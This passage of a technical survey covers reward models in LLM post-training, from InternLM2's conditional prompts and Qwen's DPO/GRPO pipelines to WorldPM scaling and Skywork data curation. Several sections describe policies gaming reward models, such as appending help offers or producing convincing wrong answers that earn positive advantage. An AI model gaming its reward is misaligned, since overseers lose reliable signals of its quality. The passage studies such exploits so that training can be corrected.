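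Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested whether reward models use added context. They had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers in which the first is better under one criterion and the second is better under another. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is whether it gives nutritional and historical facts, and the other is whether it discusses the effect on the food industry. An ordinary 7B reward model based on Mistral chose correctly 51.0% of the time without the criterion and 86.7% with it. Fine-tuning on similar pairs and some general preference data raised the accuracy with the criterion to 98.5%.

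A tougher test used an instruction to reward bad answers. A model that followed it would disagree with people's original preferences on most pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chat models. The ordinary Mistral reward model agreed with those preferences on 64.8% of pairs and the fine-tuned version on 51.8%, so both partly failed to follow the instruction. High accuracy with a sensible prompt therefore doesn't prove that a model is following the prompt, because the prompt and the model's default preference often favour the same answer.

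Another of their experiments comes closer to InternLM2's method. They gave all the pairs in each part of RewardBench the same written context, much as InternLM2 gives all the pairs in a field the same system prompt. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.3%. The model fine-tuned on pairs whose preference reverses with the context gained more, rising from 83.8% to 87.1%. Cai and colleagues do not mention using such pairs.

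Pitis and colleagues also derived a limit on the error of such a model. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate, with c for the correct context and ĉ for the one the model receives. Then

error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term is the model's error when it receives the right context, and the second is the change in its estimate when it receives a different one. InternLM2's comparison concerns only the first term, since each test set presumably got a suitable prompt. The second term can grow as the model follows prompts more closely, so assigning prompts carefully matters more with a better conditional reward model.

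More recent work has replaced the fixed list of system prompts with conditions that a developer can supply later. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a reward model to reason about several answers and rank them by a principle written in ordinary language, and aims to handle principles that were not in the training data. A judge can also write its own principles, but *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the DeepSeek-GRM paper, found in a preliminary test that these barely helped unless researchers filtered them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers the preference from examples in the model's context instead of using a written principle. It criticizes fixed sets of reward models because developers must specify them in advance while people's preferences change, and InternLM2's set of domains has the same limitation.

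### Repairing the reward model between rounds

Even a reward model that handles conflicting preferences well has flaws that the policy can exploit. As training goes on, the reward model also has to score answers from the policy that are unlike those in the original preference data. Cai and colleagues therefore alternated between training the policy and updating the reward model, over three rounds. They called the combination of conditional prompts and repeated updates COOL RLHF, for "conditional online".

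The updates came through two paths. The fast path dealt with specific exploits. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to answers that end with an offer of more help, and the policy starts adding one to every answer. After the round, the researchers would notice the pattern, compare answers from early and late in that round's training, and build pairs in which the answer with the exploit loses. According to Cai and colleagues, 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to suppress a pattern significantly.

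That is very few next to 2.4 million pairs. The focal loss may help explain why so few could be enough, since a pair that the model ranks wrongly keeps its full weight while easy pairs get almost none. But the report gives no accuracy figures before and after a patch, and does not show whether the policy then learned a closely related exploit. The fast path also depends on someone recognising the exploit. Cai and colleagues consider this easy because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, which makes exploits more frequent. That seems plausible for a repeated phrase but less so for a confident factual error.

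The slow path was meant to improve the reward model in general. The researchers collected answers from the original fine-tuned model and from early and late stages of reinforcement learning, and professional annotators compared them. This gave the reward model examples of the high-reward answers it would have to score next. Human labelling could not keep up with training, so each round used only the labels available when it began, which might include none of the current policy's answers. The fast path partly filled this gap. Across the rounds, the team gathered thousands of patches and newly labelled pairs.

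### The critic and other training choices

The team trained the policy on about 200,000 queries over about 400 iterations and released the checkpoints that did best on its validation sets. To limit forgetting, it mixed in pretraining text, about half as much as the PPO data.

Cai and colleagues initialised the critic from the reward model, without its final layer, and trained it for 50 iterations while the policy stayed frozen. Otherwise, the critic's poor early estimates could have led to harmful policy updates.

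They compared this with a critic that started from the fine-tuned chat model. The critic from the reward model had higher losses in the first few iterations, but after about 20 iterations its losses were consistently lower and the policy received higher rewards. Cai and colleagues suggest that the early losses were higher because the two tasks differ, since a reward model scores a finished answer while a critic has to predict the score. The later advantage may come from the reward model's knowledge of what makes an answer good. The higher rewards show that the policy learned to satisfy the reward model better, but a separate evaluation would be needed to show that the answers improved.

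### Before and after reinforcement learning

The table gives a selection of the scores that Cai and colleagues report for their chat models, with the fine-tuned model first and the final model, after reinforcement learning, second:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 7B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | English chat, win rate | 6.9 → 11.3 | 8.0 → 21.8 |
| MT-Bench | Two-turn English chat, out of 10 | 7.1 → 7.7 | 7.3 → 7.9 |
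| CompassArena | Chinese chat, win rate | 14.1 → 28.7 | 15.2 → 31.4 |
| AlignBench | Chinese chat, out of 10 | 4.9 → 6.1 | 5.3 → 6.8 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions | 48.5 → 45.9 | 48.7 → 42.2 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 60.9 → 60.8 | 63.7 → 63.0 |
| TriviaQA | Factual knowledge | 51.4 → 50.8 | 55.5 → 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 68.8 → 70.7 | 77.1 → 79.6 |
| MathBench-CN | Mathematics in Chinese | 43.1 → 38.0 | 47.5 → 48.0 |
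| MathBench-EN | Mathematics in English | 40.1 → 42.3 | 50.6 → 48.5 |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 61.6 → 59.2 | 67.1 → 67.7 |
| MBPP | Python programming | 47.5 → 52.5 | 63.4 → 65.8 |
| LongBench | Long documents | 48.1 → 46.1 | 46.8 → 44.8 |
| CIBench | Data analysis with tools | 39.9 → 48.9 | 46.4 → 55.4 |

Scores on the chat benchmarks improved most. The win rate on CompassArena doubled at both sizes, and the 20B model's win rate on AlpacaEval nearly tripled. On AlignBench, both models improved in all eight categories, including writing, role play and mathematics. The 7B model's reasoning score, for example, rose from 3.51 to 5.22.

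Language models grade all four of these benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo compares answers in AlpacaEval and CompassArena, and CritiqueLLM scores AlignBench. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a style that both the reward model and the judges score highly. But the nine-point gains on CIBench suggest that training did more than change the style.

Scores on exams and knowledge questions barely moved or fell slightly. Mathematics and programming results were mixed, and scores for the two model sizes often moved in opposite directions. The Chinese MathBench score fell by 5.1 points at 7B and rose by 0.5 at 20B, while the English score rose at 7B and fell at 20B. With only one score per model, there is no clear pattern. LongBench scores fell more consistently, mostly because of the code tasks, which dropped by more than seven points at both sizes.

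IFEval scores also fell at both sizes. The benchmark uses a program to check whether an answer obeys exact instructions, such as using only lower-case letters or including a certain keyword. Cai and colleagues write that InternLM2 ranks second among the 7B models and third among the larger ones on this test, but the scores they cite, 48.5 and 48.7, are from before reinforcement learning. After it, the 20B model scored 42.2, the lowest of the larger models in their table. A reward model that scores the overall quality of an answer may not penalize one missing keyword, and training would then do little to make the policy include it.

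None of these benchmarks measures how often the policy helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, so the report does not show whether the conditional reward model resolved that conflict in the policy's behaviour. The chat results also cannot be attributed specifically to the system prompts, because the final models, unlike the fine-tuned ones, went through three rounds of reinforcement learning with new preference data. Training a second policy with the reward model that had no system prompts would have separated these effects.

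## How Qwen combines human and model-made feedback

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its first-generation reward model on annotators' scores. Later generations relied more on programs and other language models, and used human preferences mainly where no correct answer exists. The team has been more specific about its sources of feedback than Shanghai AI Laboratory, which mixed human and AI labels in InternLM2's preference data without saying which prompts got which kind.

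| Model | Labels from people | Labels from programs and models | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Scores for sampled answers | Unclear | PPO |
| Qwen2 | Rankings of sampled answers | Answer matching, running code, written principles, a reward model | Offline DPO, then online DPO |
| Qwen2.5 | Preference labels, review of offline pairs | Answer matching, running code, automated preference labels | Offline DPO, then GRPO |
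| Qwen2.5-Math | No preference labels reported | Answer matching | GRPO |
| Qwen3 | Preference data for a reward model | Rules, an earlier Qwen model | A reasoning stage, then a general stage |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### The first Qwen reward model

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a scalar reward model trained on preferences in two stages. The model first learned from a very large set of comparisons, in a stage called preference-model pretraining, and then from more carefully labelled ones.

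The method comes from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which introduced a training stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human feedback, using public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The labels came from what people already did on these sites, such as reverting vandalism. The extra stage reduced the number of human comparisons needed for fine-tuning and often made the model more accurate.

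Bai and colleagues give neither the size nor the origin of Qwen's pretraining comparisons, so it is unclear whether people or models labelled them. (Qwen researchers later studied preference training on a larger scale in *WorldPM* (2025).)

People labelled the data for the second stage. The team classified prompts with about 6,600 tags and chose a diverse and complex sample of prompts. Qwen models of several sizes answered these prompts under different sampling settings, because varied answers are easier for annotators to tell apart. Annotators scored the answers using a common guideline, and the team used the scores to form comparison pairs.

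The report gives the accuracy after each stage:

| Test set | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, helpful (base) | 62.68 | 74.78 | +12.10 |
| Qwen, helpful (online) | 61.62 | 69.71 | +8.09 |
| Anthropic, helpful (base) | 76.52 | 73.98 | −2.54 |
| Anthropic, helpful (online) | 65.43 | 64.57 | −0.86 |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.60 | 69.99 | +0.39 |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit replies) | 60.05 | 60.10 | +0.05 |
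| PRM800K (mathematics) | 70.59 | 70.52 | −0.07 |

Fine-tuning improved the reward model a great deal on Qwen's own test sets but hardly at all on data about other people's preferences, and it made the model slightly worse on Anthropic's data. The annotators' labels apparently taught the model to score Qwen models' answers by Qwen's guideline, which is what the team needed for training its policy.

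Bai and colleagues say the pretrained model generalises well to unfamiliar data. This is hard to check because most of the outside test sets belong to public datasets that also have training pairs, and the undisclosed pretraining data may have included some of them.

The two Qwen test sets contain answers from models before reinforcement learning ("base") and after it ("online"). The fine-tuned reward model was five points less accurate on the online answers, the kind it would have to score as training went on. Cai and colleagues repeatedly updated InternLM2's reward model in response to the same problem.

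The team then trained the policy with PPO, sampling two answers per prompt. Like Cai and colleagues, it first trained the critic alone for 50 steps and mixed in pretraining text to limit forgetting. Cai and colleagues used about half as much pretraining text as PPO data for InternLM2, while Bai and colleagues found they needed far more pretraining text than PPO data. Bai and colleagues warn that giving this text too much weight keeps the policy from learning from the reward.

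To test the result, three annotators ranked models' answers to 300 instructions in Chinese, whereas language models graded InternLM2's chat benchmarks. The 14B model after reinforcement learning clearly beat the fine-tuned version it started from, but GPT-4 remained ahead of both. However, the Qwen team selected the instructions and set the criteria, so the annotators may have rewarded the same qualities as the people who labelled the training data.

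### Qwen2 and automated labels

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they aimed to align the model with "minimal human annotation", though people still ranked answers. The team tagged a large collection of instructions automatically, corrected the tags by hand and selected a representative set. Qwen models made some of the instructions harder by adding constraints, and several Qwen models then answered each instruction. The annotators' rankings of these answers yielded both examples for SFT and preference pairs.

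Ranking is slow, and annotators may lack the expertise or patience that some tasks require. The team therefore produced more pairs automatically, with a different source of labels for each kind of task:

- **Mathematics.** A model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. Solutions that reach the answer become the preferred ones, and those that don't become the rejected ones.
- **Code.** A model writes both the solutions and the test cases. The team runs the solutions and labels them by the results.
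- **Exact instructions.** For a constraint such as a word limit, a model writes a short Python function that checks whether an answer obeys it.
- **Safety and values.** The team wrote a set of principles and instructed a model to produce answers that follow them and answers that violate them.

These labels take little human effort to produce but can be wrong in different ways. For example, a programming problem may ask for the second-largest distinct number in a list. A model that overlooks the word "distinct" may write a test that expects 5 for the list 5, 5, 3. A correct program returns 3 and fails the test, so it becomes the rejected answer, and a program that makes the same mistake as the test becomes the preferred one.

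Nobody has to judge the answers in the pairs based on written principles, because the worse answer is the one the model wrote under instructions to break a principle. The label is fairly reliable if the model follows its instructions. But these violations may be more blatant than a policy's accidental ones, so training on these pairs may do little to help the reward model judge borderline cases.

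The team trained the policy on all these pairs with DPO. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β is a setting. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss with the score of an answer replaced by β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. At the start, the policy and its copy are identical, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket equals 1.386, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

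This first stage was offline, meaning the team had collected all the pairs beforehand. In the online stage, the current policy generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the team used DPO to train the policy on that pair. The reward model supplied all the labels, so human preferences could influence this stage only through that model's training.

In online DPO, unlike in PPO, only the order of the answers enters the loss, so the size of the reward model's scores doesn't matter. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers also avoids near-ties, where the reward model's order is least reliable. But an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model is likely to score highest, and DPO then makes that answer more probable.

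Qwen2's 72B chat model scored 77.6 on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, compared with 55.8 for Qwen1.5-72B. InternLM2 got worse on the same test after reinforcement learning. Qwen2's use of checking functions may have contributed to its gain, since both the training pairs and the benchmark rely on programs that check constraints. But Qwen2 also had better pretraining. Its 7B version still trailed Llama 3 8B by a wide margin in following instructions, which Yang and colleagues planned to fix with better post-training data.

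### Offline and online training in Qwen2.5

For Qwen2.5, the team divided tasks between an offline and an online stage according to how well reward models can score them. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) assigns mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and following exact instructions to the offline stage, on the grounds that these tasks have correct answers but reward models have trouble recognising them. The online stage covers qualities such as helpfulness and tone.

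In the offline stage, the fine-tuned model answered new prompts, and the team checked the answers by running code or matching them against known results. They paired answers that passed, marked as preferred, with answers that failed, marked as rejected. People and automated systems then reviewed the data. The team trained the policy once with DPO on the resulting set of about 150,000 pairs.

For the online stage, the team trained a reward model on labels that follow six criteria:

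| Criterion | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Stick to the facts and the given context |
| Helpfulness | Deal with the request in a useful, engaging and educational way |
| Conciseness | Avoid unnecessary length |
| Relevance | Relate every part to the request and the conversation |
| Harmlessness | Avoid encouraging illegal, immoral or harmful acts |
| Debiasing | Avoid bias over gender, race, nationality or politics |

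These criteria can conflict. If someone asks whether to repay a loan early, explaining interest and penalties makes the answer more educational but less concise. InternLM2's reward model received a system prompt that indicated which standard to apply, but the Qwen2.5 report describes no such signal and no ranking of the criteria. The labellers must have settled each conflict themselves, and their choices may have varied.

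The prompts came from public data and a more difficult private collection. Qwen checkpoints from different stages of training (after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) generated the answers. This should help with a weakness of the first Qwen reward model, which did worse on answers from policies that had gone through reinforcement learning. People labelled some of the pairs and automated systems labelled others. The team also added the DPO pairs, so the reward model learned partly from the results of correctness checks.

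The team then trained the policy with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt and taking the prompts in descending order of the variance in their reward model scores. Because GRPO gives tiny, possibly random score differences as much weight as large ones, it makes sense to base the early updates on clear differences.

High variance in reward scores does not guarantee a good signal. Scores may vary because some answers are better, or because the reward model reacts strongly to something irrelevant, such as formatting. Unless it stops early, training still reaches the low-variance prompts and amplifies their noise. The published description doesn't compare this order with a random one.

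The reward model and the policy also trained on the same prompts. The reward model therefore does not have to score answers on unfamiliar topics, but it may have memorised which answers won on these prompts, in which case its scores for new answers to them would be less reliable.

Qwen also used models to select training data before reinforcement learning. A general reward model and a mathematical one filtered the synthetic text for pretraining. For SFT, a critic model and a group of cooperating models scored the answers, and the team kept only those that every scoring system rated flawless. Model judgements would therefore have influenced the online stage even if people had labelled every preference pair, because the policies that generated the answers were trained on this filtered data.

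For Qwen2.5-Turbo, which accepts inputs of up to a million tokens, the team used only short prompts in reinforcement learning. The team says it did this because training on long inputs is expensive and few reward models can score answers to them. It found that training on short prompts still improved the model's answers to long ones.

The 72B chat model scored 81.2 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts for which language models grade the answers, compared with 48.1 for Qwen2-72B. Its IFEval score rose from 77.6 to 84.1. These scores do not show how much the new reward pipeline contributed, because the team also increased the pretraining data from 7 to 18 trillion tokens and doubled the number of SFT examples.

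### Joining a learned score to a correctness check

For mathematics, the Qwen team used a reward model together with an answer checker. They trained the reward model on 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, each with six sampled solutions (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*). They labelled a solution positive if its final answer was right and negative otherwise, and dropped problems whose six solutions were all right or all wrong.

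If k of the six solutions are right, they form k(6 − k) pairs with the wrong ones, and the loss is the average over these pairs:

loss = −1/(k(6 − k)) · Σ log σ(r_right − r_wrong)

One right solution gives five pairs and three give nine. Averaging keeps a problem with more pairs from counting more than the others.

Yang and colleagues wanted this model to provide more detailed feedback than the final answer does, including on intermediate steps. Yet its labels depend only on the final answer. A solution in which two errors cancel out counts as positive, and one that makes a slip in the last line counts as negative. The reward model may still learn that careful reasoning tends to lead to right answers, but nothing in its training data shows which step went wrong. (The team's later process reward models address this directly.)

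For reinforcement learning, the team selected problems of medium difficulty. Fine-tuned models of several sizes solved each problem eight times, and the team kept those with two to five right answers, which left 66,000 problems. The reward for an answer is

r = σ(α · r_m) + (r_v − 1)

where r_m is the reward model's score, r_v is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and α is 0.5. The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1. For a right answer the second term is zero, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. For a wrong answer the second term is −1, so the reward lies between −1 and 0. According to the formula, then, a wrong answer can never outscore a right one, however much the reward model likes it.

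Here is an example with four answers, using the GRPO formula for the advantages:

| Answer | r_v | r_m | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with the check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well reasoned | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Right, poorly reasoned | 1 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, but convincing | 0 | 6 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −1.00 |
| Wrong and poorly reasoned | 0 | −2 | −0.73 | −1.44 | −1.00 |

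The convincing wrong answer has by far the highest learned score but still ranks below both right answers. The learned score ranks answers within each class, right or wrong. It also provides a training signal when all the answers are right or all are wrong, which the check alone would not.

The formula ranks correct answers above wrong ones, but a wrong answer can still get a positive advantage. Training used groups of 32 answers. Suppose eight are right with a reward of 0.7, 23 are wrong with −0.7, and one is wrong but convincing, with −0.05. The mean is −0.33, so the convincing wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.46, and GRPO makes it more probable. With the check alone, its advantage would have been −0.58. Training can therefore still reinforce wrong answers that the reward model overrates, especially on hard problems, where most answers in the group are wrong. Choosing problems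 of medium difficulty reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Yang and colleagues tested the reward model by having it choose the best of eight solutions, and compared this with taking the most common final answer. The table gives averages over seven English benchmarks, without the use of a Python interpreter:

| Policy | One solution | Most common of eight | Reward model's choice of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
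| 1.5B | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| 7B | 62.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| 72B | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

They describe the reward model's choices as substantially better across almost all benchmarks and models. This holds for the smaller policies, but for the 72B policy the average advantage over choosing the most common answer was only 0.6 points. On MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 72B policy scored 80.1 with the reward model's choices, compared with 84.9 with the most common answer and 80.8 with a single solution. A reward model seems to add less as the policy gets stronger, probably because the remaining wrong solutions are harder to spot.

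Choosing among finished solutions also differs from training a policy, because the policy can adapt to the reward model's flaws. Yang and colleagues do not report a policy trained with the check alone, which would have been the natural comparison for the combined reward.

### Three kinds of reward in Qwen3

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training. The first two, fine-tuning on long worked solutions and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, build up reasoning. The third teaches the model to answer with or without visible reasoning, and the fourth applies reinforcement learning to a wide range of general tasks. This last stage uses three kinds of reward:

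- **Rules.** A program checks tasks with exact requirements, such as following an instruction about format. For a request for exactly three bullet points, it can count them.
- **A model with a reference answer.** The team gives Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an earlier chat model, both the policy's answer and a reference answer, and prompts it to score the first against the second. This suits questions that have a known answer but many ways of expressing it. If the reference is "the Peace of Westphalia", a model can accept "the treaties signed at Münster and Osnabrück in 1648", which a text-matching program would reject.
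- **A model without a reference answer.** A scalar reward model trained on human preference data scores open-ended requests, such as one for a wedding toast, where the aim is to make answers more helpful and engaging.

In Qwen2.5-Math, a learned score and a correctness check applied to the same answer. In Qwen3's general stage, the kind of task determines the kind of reward. If each prompt gets only one kind, the three kinds do not need a common scale under GRPO, because the algorithm compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The choice of reward for each prompt then matters a great deal, much as the choice of system prompt did for InternLM2. A request for a short factual biography, for example, could go to a reference-based judge that checks the dates or to a reward model that gives higher scores to lively writing.

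For the second kind of reward, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges Qwen3's answers against a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had gone through reinforcement learning with the Qwen2.5 reward model, so any bias it picked up there could affect its judgements of Qwen3. The reference answer limits this because the judge mainly has to compare two answers, but it helps less when a question has many good answers.

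These rewards shaped the smaller Qwen3 models only indirectly. The team trained those models to imitate the larger ones, which it found worked better and took less compute than reinforcement learning. A flaw in the reward could therefore still reach a smaller model through the larger model's answers.

### What Alibaba has not disclosed

The Qwen team appears to have published no comparable account of the rewards for its general text models from Qwen3.5 onward. It is therefore unknown whether Alibaba still uses the three kinds of reward, which model now compares answers with references, or whether people still label preferences for open-ended requests.

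Even Qwen's detailed reports do not give the proportion of human labels. For Qwen2, people ranked answers and automated methods produced a "substantial volume" of further data, but neither amount is public. The Qwen2.5 report gives the number of offline training pairs, but not the size of the reward model's training set or the share that people labelled. Qwen3's preference data comes from people, but its size is unknown. Skywork and DeepSeek have disclosed more. Skywork's first dataset can be broken down by the source of its labels, and DeepSeek gave the number of preference pairs used for R1's helpfulness reward.

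The reports also lack an experiment that compares human and model-made labels. The team could have had people and models label the same pairs of answers, trained a reward model on each set of labels, and then trained a policy with each reward model. In Skywork's experiments, which come closest to this, human filtering helped far more than filtering by language models alone. But Skywork's annotators had tools to help them, and its pairs came mostly from public datasets, so the result may not hold for Qwen's annotators or for answers from Qwen's own policies.

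## What larger models and more data do for preference models

Preference labels cost money whether people or models produce them, so a developer needs to know how much more of them will improve a reward model. For ordinary language models, the gain from more data is fairly predictable because loss on unseen text follows a power law. Each doubling of model size or training data cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage.

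Two studies from 2025 looked for similar behaviour in preference models and got different results. Researchers from the Qwen team and Fudan University found that some abilities improved steadily as they added millions of forum votes. Skywork found that adding millions of preference pairs brought almost no improvement until it cleaned the labels.

### Turning forum votes into labels

*WorldPM*, published in May 2025, greatly scaled up the kind of preference pretraining used for Qwen's first reward model, using votes from question-and-answer sites. The researchers scored each answer by subtracting its downvotes from its upvotes, counting acceptance by the person who asked as one more upvote. They then drew two answers to the same question at random and labelled the one with the higher score as preferred. In one training pair, a web developer asks where to start freelancing, and the two answers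 have 11 and 8 votes.

The researchers first trained a 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It scored 84.4 on RewardBench with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit data and 69.0 with Quora data. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave a score of 83.3. Much of what the model learned from votes on mathematics therefore carried over to chat and safety.

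They also concluded that the size of the vote gap hardly matters. That is true on most of their tests, but on RewardBench, pairs with a gap of one or two votes gave a score of 79.9, while pairs with larger gaps gave 84 to 86.

The main experiment in "WorldPM: Scaling Human Preference Modeling" trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on 15 million preference pairs collected from StackExchange, using the Bradley–Terry loss and each pair only once. After about 12.6 million pairs, the 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. They show the drop in only one run and do not test this explanation.

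### Three patterns

The researchers measured the Bradley–Terry loss on twelve test sets as training went on:

| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed answers (3 sets) | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Objective answers (6 sets) | No improvement | Mixed | Improves on all six |
| Subjective preferences (3 sets) | No steady improvement | No steady improvement | No steady improvement |

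In the tests on flawed answers, the worse answer reads well but contains an inserted error, misses the question or is incomplete. The loss fell as a power law with more training data at all three model sizes. The researchers infer that some of the weaknesses that policies exploit in reward models come from too little training data.

The test sets with objective answers cover mathematics, code, science questions and exact instructions. The 7B model improved slightly on two of the six sets but got worse on the harder ones, such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Only the 72B model improved on all six. The researchers call this emergence, but they tested only three sizes, so they cannot tell where between 7B and 72B the change happens or whether it is gradual.

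For subjective preferences, the labels came from Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and GPT-4. The losses soon levelled off or rose, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B model.

The choice of measure may explain part of the subjective result. If a model orders 70% of pairs correctly and all its score differences have size 1, its average loss is 0.61. If the differences grow to 3 and the model still orders the same pairs correctly, the loss rises to 0.95. A model that becomes more confident can therefore look worse on a test set with many disputed labels.

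Safety tests also gave mixed results. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. The researchers link this to the models' growing caution about questions that only sound harmful, such as one about weapons in a video game.

### Does style explain the subjective results?

The researchers suspected that larger and better-trained models care less about style, while many annotators still reward it. To test this, they predicted the labels from

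R = α·D + β·Z

where D is the difference between the two answers' scores and Z stands for their differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. They chose α and β to fit the labels as well as possible, and compared the result with a fit in which β is zero. If annotators often chose the longer answer and the preference model ignored length, the Z term would supply the missing information and lower the loss.

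On the Arena and GPT-4 labels, the benefit of adding Z grew with training and model size, as the explanation predicts. With style accounted for, the 72B model also beat the 7B model, except on the GPT-4 labels.

The model made the same shift away from style when trained on the forum data. It was right 82% of the time from early on when the longer answer had won, but its accuracy when the shorter one had won started at 57% and improved slowly throughout training.

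The researchers then had WorldPM models choose the best of 256 answers to chat prompts. On Arena-Hard, which instructs its judge to value concise answers, the choices kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't, the 72B model's choices were best after 0.6 million pairs.

More data did not improve the subjective results even after controlling for style, and the researchers leave the cause open. Overconfidence is an unlikely cause, because fitting α rescales the scores. Style is also a poor explanation for HelpSteer2, where adding Z to control for it made almost no difference and the loss still did not fall with more data.

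The best fine-tuned WorldPM model reached 68.9% on the Arena pairs in the PPE test set, even with the style correction. Noisy labels had not limited accuracy to that level either, since Skywork's best 8B model trained only on filtered data later reached 77.3% on the same pairs.

A simpler explanation is that StackExchange voters and Arena users want different things. When Liu and colleagues compared public preference datasets, a reward model trained on about 100,000 Arena comparisons scored 69.4 on PPE's Arena pairs, while one trained on all the datasets scored 65.5. But the Arena-trained model averaged only 61.7 over seven benchmarks. For subjective tests, whose preferences the data records seems to matter more than how many pairs it contains.

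### WorldPM as a starting point

A preference model trained on forum votes can still be useful if it makes later training more effective. The researchers fine-tuned models with and without WorldPM training on three datasets: HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (800,000). They describe all three as human preference data, although UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model. The table shows some of the 72B results, without WorldPM first and with it second:

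| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, Arena preferences | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| PPE, mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| RM-Bench, code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| OffsetBias, flawed answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| RMB, harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

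The gains were largest with the smallest dataset and on objective tests. With 800,000 pairs, most gains were small and some scores fell. *WorldPM* reports gains as relative percentages, so it lists the 8.5-point gain on code as 14%.

WorldPM training, which uses forum votes, did not replace ordinary preference data. The 72B model with WorldPM training and 7,000 preference pairs scored lower on seven of eight objective tests than the model with 800,000 pairs and no WorldPM training. Most of the benefit of WorldPM training came from the first 5 million votes.

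The researchers then used GRPO to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, with two 72B reward models. Both were trained on Alibaba's own preference data, but only one started from WorldPM. The researchers reported resulting gains of 4% to 8% on their in-house tests. The gains in code (7.9 points), exact instructions (5.0) and creative writing (4.6) fall within that range, but mathematics improved by only 2.3 points and open questions by 1.1.

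Outsiders cannot check these figures because neither the tests nor the preference data are public. On public chat benchmarks, the gains were smaller, at 2.1 points on Arena-Hard and 0.1 on AlpacaEval. Other developers can still test a released version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), the POLAR paper, uses that version as one of its baselines.

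The researchers note that developers now need reward models mainly for subjective tasks, where more votes did not help. For these tasks, they recommend improving annotation rather than adding pretraining data, a position close to Skywork's.

### Curated and uncurated pairs at Skywork

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of data volume on an early version of SynPref-40M with 16 million pairs. After each round of curation, they trained one reward model on all the pairs collected so far with their original labels, and another on only the pairs that had passed the human and model checks. These are the average benchmark scores:

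| Pairs collected up to | Uncurated | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| Round 3 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| Round 5 | 72.5 | 76.8 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 |

The filtered sets did better than the uncurated ones despite being smaller, so their advantage was not due to having more data. In the automatic stage that followed, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement over the seed data, while the curated data produced its largest gains.

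Each round added pairs that resembled the reward model's latest mistakes, so the kind of data changed along with the amount. The filtered column therefore does not isolate the effect of the amount. Random subsets of the finished dataset would have shown that effect more clearly.

In a single training run on the curated mixture, an 8B model overtook the best earlier open reward model, which has 70B parameters, after only 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues report diminishing returns beyond that point, and suggest that developers stop adding data when another million curated pairs raises the average score by less than about 0.3 points.

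### Small new models and large old ones

The finished V2 models allow a comparison across sizes. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more polished style.

| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | PPE, Arena preferences | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 | 54.8 |
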